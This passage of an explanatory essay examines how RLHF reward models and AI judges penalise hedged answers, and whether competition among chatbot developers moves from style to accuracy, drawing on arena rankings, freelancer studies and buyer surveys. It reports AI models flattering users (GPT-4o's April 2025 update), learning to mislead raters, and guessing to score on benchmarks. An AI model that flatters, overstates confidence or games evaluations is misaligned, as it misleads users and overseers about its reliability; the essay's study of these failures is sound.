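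The increases in the table are therefore a poor estimate of RLHF's usual effect. They show what it can do when neither the reward model nor the language model has access to the truth. This also happens outside the laboratory, for example when a rater without a library catalogue compares two invented titles for Adam Kalai's dissertation. When the truth was available, the same kind of training made the model more accurate.

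RLHF is also not the source of most false statements. Kalai and colleagues show that a model trained only to predict text will make errors on facts that follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in its training data appear only once, it should get at least 20% of birthday questions wrong. They also cite research in which RLHF and similar methods reduced some false claims, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions.

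### AI judges

Researchers and developers often use language models to grade answers because models are cheaper than people. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested five such judges, including GPT-4o. Each received a question, a reference answer and a chatbot's answer, either unchanged or with a phrase of certainty or a hedge added by the researchers. The table shows how often two of the judges accepted correct answers from GPT-4.

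| Judge | Plain | Phrase of certainty | Hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% |
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% |

The smaller judge rejected about half of the correct answers that contained a hedge, even though it was given the right answer. The order of preference, with plain answers first and hedged ones last, matches the scores from OpenAssistant's reward model. Larger judges were less biased, so current ones may do better. But when judges compared a stronger model's answers with a weaker model's, hedges in the stronger model's answers switched more than 30% of the verdicts to the weaker model. A developer who used such a judge to supply rewards would train the model to avoid hedges.

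Human judges in the same study based their verdicts on correctness and showed no bias against hedges. They had the reference answer, unlike the crowdworkers who missed errors in assertive text. The study also cites research in which AI judges favoured attractively presented answers whether or not they were valid.

### Rewarding the right thing

If developers reward a model only when an answer key or a program confirms its answer, the model gets no reward for errors that human raters miss. Wen and colleagues trained a version of their models this way, and it became more accurate and misled evaluators far less often. The method works only for questions with a checkable answer, such as maths problems and code.

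Right-or-wrong scoring favours guessing over admitting ignorance, and it gives hedged and assertive correct answers the same credit. Kalai and colleagues argue that adding a few special tests for hallucination won't remove the incentive to guess while the main benchmarks reward it, so developers should change how those benchmarks are scored instead.

Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. Model A answers "I don't know" to the other 40, while model B guesses and gets 10 of them right. With one point for each right answer and no penalty for wrong ones, A scores 60 and B scores 70. If each wrong answer loses a point, A still scores 60 but B drops to 40. With a penalty of *k* points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above *k* / (1 + *k*), which is 50% for a one-point penalty, 75% for three points and 90% for nine. Such a rule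 teaches a model when to answer "I don't know", but an answer with "probably" would still score the same as one with "certainly" unless the test also scored the wording.

For questions without an answer key, Zhou and colleagues suggest training raters to notice their own bias against hedges and adding more hedged examples to the data. They tested neither idea, and they warn that swapping the labels in existing data could introduce new biases. Wen and colleagues' evaluators had experience and completed warm-up examples, but they still accepted between 48% and 70% of the trained models' wrong answers, depending on the setting. Giving raters a source to check against would probably help more than telling them to watch for tone.

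Fein and colleagues corrected the reward models instead. They recorded a reward model's activations for pairs of answers that differed only in a hedge, then averaged the differences to find a direction that represents hedging. They removed the component along that direction before the model computed its score. Afterwards, the reward models tended to favour direct answers on questions they got right and hedged answers on questions they got wrong. Their average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%.

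A related correction, aimed at labels such as "confidence: high", worked less consistently. At full strength, it raised the correlation between a reward model's preferred label and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 in one model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another. The second model already used the labels fairly well, and the correction removed useful information along with the bias. When a user suggested a wrong answer, reward models that could otherwise identify the right one favored the user's answer between 24% and 63% of the time. Fein and colleagues found no correction of this kind that reduced this agreement without also making the models less likely to agree with users who were right.

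### Fitting the wording to the confidence afterwards

Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, leave the model as it is and rewrite its answers. In one version of the method, the model answers each question 20 times, and the share of answers that agree in meaning serves as its confidence. A correction learned from questions with known answers then adjusts that figure. For example, an answer given in 12 of 20 attempts has a raw confidence of 60%, which is corrected to 45% if such answers are right only 45% of the time. The program then looks up hedges that readers take to mean about that level of confidence and has another model work them into the answer.

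On three sets of questions, this version reduced the mismatch between the confidence that answers expressed and how often they were right by 45% to 59%, more than asking the model to hedge did. When Yeh and colleagues learned the correction on one set of questions and applied it to another, it reduced the mismatch by 30% to 62%.

Three language models rated the answers in place of human readers throughout. Yeh and colleagues compared the models' ratings with human ones, but no people used the rewritten answers, so we don't know whether readers would judge them better. Answering 20 times also multiplies the computation needed. The method changes only the wording, so a wrong answer remains wrong, though with a warning attached. If a developer later trained a model on ratings of the rewritten answers, raters who dislike hedges could push it back towards unhedged statements.

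### What developers disclose

In the best-known public failure of this kind, GPT-4o flattered users after an update in April 2025. Lambert describes the chatbot praising implausible claims and telling a user who felt like both a "god" and a "prophet" that this was "incredibly powerful". OpenAI soon withdrew the update. Chandna and colleagues accept that production systems have learned to mislead people, but attribute this to training on user feedback, which they consider importantly different from training on annotators' ratings.

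Three of the four researchers behind the proposal to rescore benchmarks worked at OpenAI. In their paper, they explain why models guess and what evaluators should change, but they don't report how OpenAI trains or rewards its own models. The developers of the newer open reward models do describe how they curated data to remove the preference for length. They also publish the models, which let outsiders find both the overcorrection and the remaining penalty on hedges.

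OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not released the reward models behind their main chatbots. Outsiders also don't know what instructions the companies' raters receive, how long raters spend on each comparison, whether they can look up the facts, or how much weight preference ratings carry compared with checkable rewards. Fein and colleagues suspect that reward models also respond to the writing styles of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, but could not test this without access to those models' word probabilities.

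Researchers need both versions of a model to compare its wording before and after the ratings stage, as Zhou and colleagues did. Meta released base and chat versions of Llama 2, but companies that sell access to closed models usually offer only the finished version.

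## Whether competition moves to accuracy when every model writes well

RLHF pushes every developer towards answers that sound confident and read well. If all developers arrive at much the same style, that style can no longer win customers for any of them. On this argument, buyers will then choose between models on accuracy, and developers will have to compete on it.

The argument fits the logistic formula that reward models use, with the gap between two answers split into a part for accuracy and a part for style:

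probability that buyers choose A over B = 1 / (1 + e^−(*p* × accuracy difference + *q* × style difference))

The weights *p* and *q* measure how much buyers respond to each difference; *p* is not a probability. Suppose both weights are 1, and model A leads by 0.5 in accuracy but trails by 1 in style. The sum is −0.5, and buyers choose A 38% of the time. If the styles become equal, the sum is 0.5 and buyers choose A 62% of the time, even though their tastes haven't changed.

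The result depends on *p*, which is small when buyers can't tell which answers are right. The table repeats the calculation with *p* = 0.2.

| Weight on accuracy | A trails by 1 in style | Equal style |
|---|---|---|
| *p* = 1 | 38% | 62% |
| *p* = 0.2 | 29% | 52% |

With the smaller weight, equal style removes A's disadvantage but leaves buyers almost equally likely to choose either model. Price, habit or a familiar brand would then decide most choices.

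Even when models write equally well, developers still gain by improving style. With accuracy and style both weighted at 1, a developer that starts level with its rival wins 62% of choices if it improves either one by 0.5. This incentive disappears only if style reaches a point where it can't improve further. Grammar has such a limit, because a text without mistakes can't become more grammatical, but it is much less clear that tone, length and layout do.

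### How far style moves the rankings

Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and now Arena, ranks models by users' votes between pairs of anonymous answers. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) adds style to the ranking formula much as the formula above does, with a strength score for each model and a coefficient for each style feature. The features are the answer's length and its numbers of headers, bold phrases and lists. Each is measured as the difference between the two answers' values divided by the sum of those values.

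The table shows how some models' ranks changed once the formula allowed for these features. Models can share a rank.

| Model | Original rank | Length controlled | Formatting controlled | Both controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

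These are some of the larger moves. Of the 20 models that LMSYS listed, 14 moved by three places or fewer, and the leader stayed in first place.

Style had a modest effect on any single choice. Length had the largest coefficient, at 0.249, against 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If LMSYS scaled each feature by its standard deviation, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival would win about 56% of the time between otherwise equal models. An advantage of that size on all four features would raise this to about 58%. The invented example, in which one unit of style alone gives a 73% win rate, therefore overstates the effect of style. Small advantages could still move a model many places because the models in the middle of the table were so close together.

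The controlled ranking adjusts for length and formatting, but it still reflects helpfulness, tone and everything else that voters like, so it is not a ranking by accuracy. The control may also remove too much. LMSYS points out that the analysis is observational and that longer answers can be better, as when a model explains its reasoning step by step.

Arena's *Sentiment Control* later added controls for the number of emojis and for tone, which a Gemini model rated on a five-step scale, because newer models seemed more emotionally expressive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Neutral answers, which the rating scheme defined as calm and factual, lost to answers of every other tone except mildly negative. With the new controls, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 fell in the ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose.

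The 64% is a raw win rate, so part of it may come from cheerful models being better in other ways. Even so, it suggests that style had not converged by 2025. Models that all wrote fluent English still differed in how cheerful they were, and voters responded to that. The convergence argument is right about fluency if that means grammar and organisation, but developers can still vary other things.

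### Llama 4 in the arena

That experimental version of Llama 4 shows what a developer could gain by tuning for voters. In April 2025, Meta's new model Maverick climbed to second place on LMArena, but Tech Edition (2025) reported that the ranked version was not the one developers could download. Meta's website described the ranked version as "optimised for conversationality". LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the votes with the answers, and The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes the experimental version's answers as consistently longer and more formatted, with frequent emoticons. The downloadable version placed 32nd when the site added it, according to a user's post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

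The 30-place gap between the two versions is not a clean measure of style, because tuning a model for conversation may also change how often it is right. But a rise in accuracy is unlikely to explain so large a gap. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks the released model 15th of 101 at its release on a separate index that combines many capability tests. That index covers different models from the arena, so the ranks can't be compared directly, but the released model was clearly not weak.

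Competition also led to a correction within days, because rivals and hobbyists could download the released model and compare it with the leaderboard version. LMArena criticised Meta for not making it clearer that it had customised the model for human preference, and announced a change to its policies (quoted in Willison, 2025). The rules had not specifically forbidden customised versions, as heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes, and Meta had labelled the model experimental. Outsiders cannot compare versions of a closed model this way, since the one on the leaderboard is usually the only one there is.

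### When good cover letters became cheap

Labour economists have studied a job market in which good writing suddenly became available to everyone. Employers used to learn something about applicants from a well-tailored application, because it took time to write and able workers had more to gain from spending that time. Michael Spence described this kind of signal in 1973. It is informative only while it is harder to produce for people who lack the quality it indicates.

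Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied about 61,000 small coding jobs and 2.7 million applications on Freelancer.com from January 2021 to July 2024. Each application had a price and a short written proposal. They used a language model to score proposals from 0 to 18 on questions such as whether the writer had evidently read the job post, then estimated how much employers cared about the score. The table shows the price cut that would have raised a worker's chance of being hired as much as a one-standard-deviation increase in the score or in the worker's reputation on the site.

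| | Before ChatGPT | After March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average proposal score | 5.16 | 7.50 |
| Standard deviation of scores | 2.96 | 4.63 |
| Value of a better proposal | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Value of a better reputation | $27.96 | $46.24 |

Employers gave less weight to the writing, as the convergence argument predicts, but they did so because the writing was no longer a valid cue. Before ChatGPT, each extra point on the scale went with a 1.7-percentage-point higher chance that the worker finished the job with a five-star rating. Afterwards there was no such link. The proposals had not become more alike, since their scores varied more than before. In the formula, this is a fall in *q* despite larger differences in style.

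More than a year after ChatGPT's release, employers still valued a better proposal more than half as much as they used to, even though it no longer predicted anything about the work. Some may have enjoyed dealing with people who wrote well, but it seems at least as likely that employers were slow to stop relying on the cue.

Employers couldn't see ability itself, so they then turned to reputation. Galdin and Silbert estimate that reputation and the other visible traits explain only about 3% of the variation in workers' ability. They also used a model of the market to simulate the earlier period without written proposals. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often, partly because abler workers tended to charge more and had no way to show why.

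A second study of the same site, *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025), examined a button launched in April 2023 that wrote cover letters for paying members. After the launch, the correlation between a tailored letter and a reply from the employer fell by 52%, while the correlation between reputation and a reply rose by 22%. The drop was larger among employers who had recently hired in the same field. But the study found no change in overall hiring, job completion or wages over the five months after the launch, so the harm in the simulation may be slow to appear or smaller in practice.

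Employers who hire freelancers can learn to discount good writing, and those with recent experience do it more. They then turn to the next thing they can see, which may not be accuracy. Both findings may carry over to chatbots, but these employers saw the finished work and had money at stake, unlike most people who ask a chatbot a question. For AI models, the nearest equivalent of a freelancer's reputation is the developer's name.

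### What business buyers look for

Morning Consult's *The State of Enterprise AI* (2026) reports on a July 2026 poll of 3,003 American managers with a say in business decisions. At companies with 5,000 or more employees, 78% called "accuracy and quality of outputs" very important in deciding whether to keep or change an AI platform, more than any other factor. Security followed at 75% and legal compliance at 73%, while total cost came eighth of 12 factors, at 52%. Among the large companies that had changed their setup in the past year, 49% gave better quality or performance as a major reason and 22% gave lower cost.

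Companies that build products on top of AI models give a similar answer. The investment firm ICONIQ surveyed about 300 executives for its *2026 State of AI*, and reliability and accuracy came first. Cost came second, probably because builders pay for every request.

These survey answers are weaker evidence for the convergence argument than they look. Buyers are unlikely to tell a pollster that they chose a supplier for its writing style. The Morning Consult item also combines accuracy with quality, so a manager impressed by a polished report could honestly select it. Many studies have found that readers overrate well-written answers, which suggests that many buyers who believe they are choosing on accuracy are partly choosing on style.

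Evidence from buyers points in both directions. In a 2025 survey by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, 61% of respondents named performance as the reason to switch provider and 36% named price, but heise online's *Changing of the guard* reports that only 11% had switched in the previous twelve months. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026), a survey of 100 executives at large companies by an investor in OpenAI, found that 65% preferred to buy from established suppliers when they could, citing trust, integration with their existing systems and simple purchasing. This preference resembles the turn to reputation on Freelancer.com.

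The same survey found that 81% of companies use three or more families of models, which lets them compare. Less than a year earlier, the share was 68%. Wang, Kahl and Xu note that developers' satisfaction with Microsoft's Copilot dropped by 48 points on a standard scale after they tried a rival, Cursor. One would expect programmers in particular to notice a difference, and their case is a reason to think that *p* rises when people can test two products side by side.

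### Fewer errors are harder to compare

Leading models still make many factual errors on hard questions, so they can still compete on accuracy. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) contains 6,000 questions from 42 subjects. Its index runs from −100 to 100 and subtracts wrong answers from right ones, with no penalty for admitting ignorance, so a model that is wrong as often as it is right gets 0. In November 2025 the best score was 4.8, and only three models scored above zero. By April 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard with 33. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 44, with Claude Fable 5.1 at 43.

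This fast progress fits the view that developers now compete on accuracy. Customers may not have driven it, though, since developers have other reasons to reduce errors and a more capable model tends to know more anyway. Models also still make many errors. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest share of right answers in Artificial Analysis's results, 67%, but its index of 43 implies that it got roughly 24% of the questions wrong. The questions are much harder than what most people ask, so the error rate in ordinary use is lower.

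"Accuracy" also covers both answering correctly and avoiding false answers, and the model that is best at one may not be best at the other. In April, GPT-5.5 had the highest share of right answers, 57%, but an index of only 20, which implies that it was wrong on about 37%. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was wrong on no more than 24%. *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards* reports that GPT-5.5 had broader knowledge than its peers but was less likely to say when it lacked an answer. Artificial Analysis (2025) had found a similar difference a few months earlier, when Grok 4 got the most questions right but Claude 4.1 Opus led the index because it made fewer false claims. A buyer who wants the most right answers should therefore choose a different model from a buyer who most fears a false one, but the formula can't show this because it uses a single accuracy difference.

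As errors become rarer, buyers will find it harder to tell which model makes fewer. Suppose model A is wrong 10% of the time and model B 20%. A buyer who checks about 200 answers from each has an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the error rates fall to 1% and 2%, the buyer would need to check about 2,300 from each for the same chance. Two answers to the same question would also differ in accuracy less often. If the models' errors are independent, exactly one model is wrong on 26% of questions at the higher error rates and on 3% at the lower ones. On nearly all the rest both are right, and the user can prefer one answer only for its style, speed or price.

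Even a test with an answer key has this limit. With 6,000 questions, chance alone moves a score on the index by about a point, so the gap between 44 and 43 is weak evidence of which of the two leading models is more accurate.

A company with its own set of questions and known answers could run 2,300 checks in an afternoon. It would have good reason to, because at a million answers a year, a 2% error rate produces 10,000 more errors than a 1% rate. A person who asks a few questions a day would have to check every answer for years to notice the difference. Competition on accuracy therefore seems likely for programmers and for business customers who test, but much less likely for general chatbots, where *p* may shrink as the models improve.

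### Trust that rises for every model at once

When two models write equally well, their style doesn't affect which one readers choose, but it still inflates readers' estimates of each model's accuracy. Suppose two models are right 80% and 75% of the time, and polished writing raises readers' estimates of both by 10 percentage points. Readers judge them to be right 90% and 85% of the time, and correctly choose the first. But if they check an answer only when they think the chance of error is above 15%, they won't check either model's answers, though they would have checked both with accurate estimates.

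In this example, choosing the more accurate model matters less than checking its answers. A reader who uses the better model without checking accepts 20 wrong answers in every 100. If checking catches half of the errors, a reader who uses the worse model and checks accepts 12 or 13. Readers could therefore accept more errors in a market where everyone chose the more accurate model than in one where people chose less well but kept checking.

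Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* raises the same worry that people may stop checking AI once it is right often enough. It cites a March 2026 paper in which service workers failed to check AI-written material mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors.

No single developer has much reason to make its model hedge honestly, because it would lose customers to rivals whose models still sounded sure, as happened among the human advisers who competed for buyers. The best hope is probably buyers who bear the losses from a model's mistakes. A hospital or bank that is liable for a false statement has a reason to want a model that admits doubt, and the weight that large companies give to legal risk suggests that some would pay for one. Individual users seldom have that much at stake in any one answer.

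### Data that would decide between the readings

What has happened so far fits two interpretations. One is that style is a temporary advantage, errors on hard questions are falling quickly, and buyers who say they want accuracy are starting to get it. The other is that developers keep finding new kinds of style, and buyers who can't see accuracy rely on reputation and habit. The arena votes can't show which is right, because nobody recorded which answers were true.

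An experiment could test whether competition has moved to accuracy. Researchers would take questions with known answers, collect answers from two models, and have an editor rewrite both in one common style without changing the claims. Some people would choose between the originals and others between the rewritten versions. If the more accurate model does better in the rewritten pairs than in the originals, differences in style are still making accuracy harder to see. If it does well in both, the models' styles have already converged. If it wins about half the time in both, style was never the obstacle, and people can't tell which answers are right. The last result would take the most work to establish, because about 140 choices can distinguish a 62% win rate from chance, but the 52% in the table at the start of this section would require about 3,100.

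The two readings imply different trends, so researchers would have to repeat the experiment with each year's models to distinguish them. In 2024, LMSYS hoped to run randomised trials of length and formatting. These would be a first step, but without an answer key they would measure only *q*.

The developers have better data than any outsider could collect. They sometimes release an update that reduces factual errors without changing the tone, or one that changes mainly the tone. Their records would show which kind of update keeps customers, and whether companies and individuals respond differently. To find out whether people trust AI too much overall, someone would also need to ask ordinary users every year how often they think their chatbot is right, and test the same chatbot on the same kinds of question.
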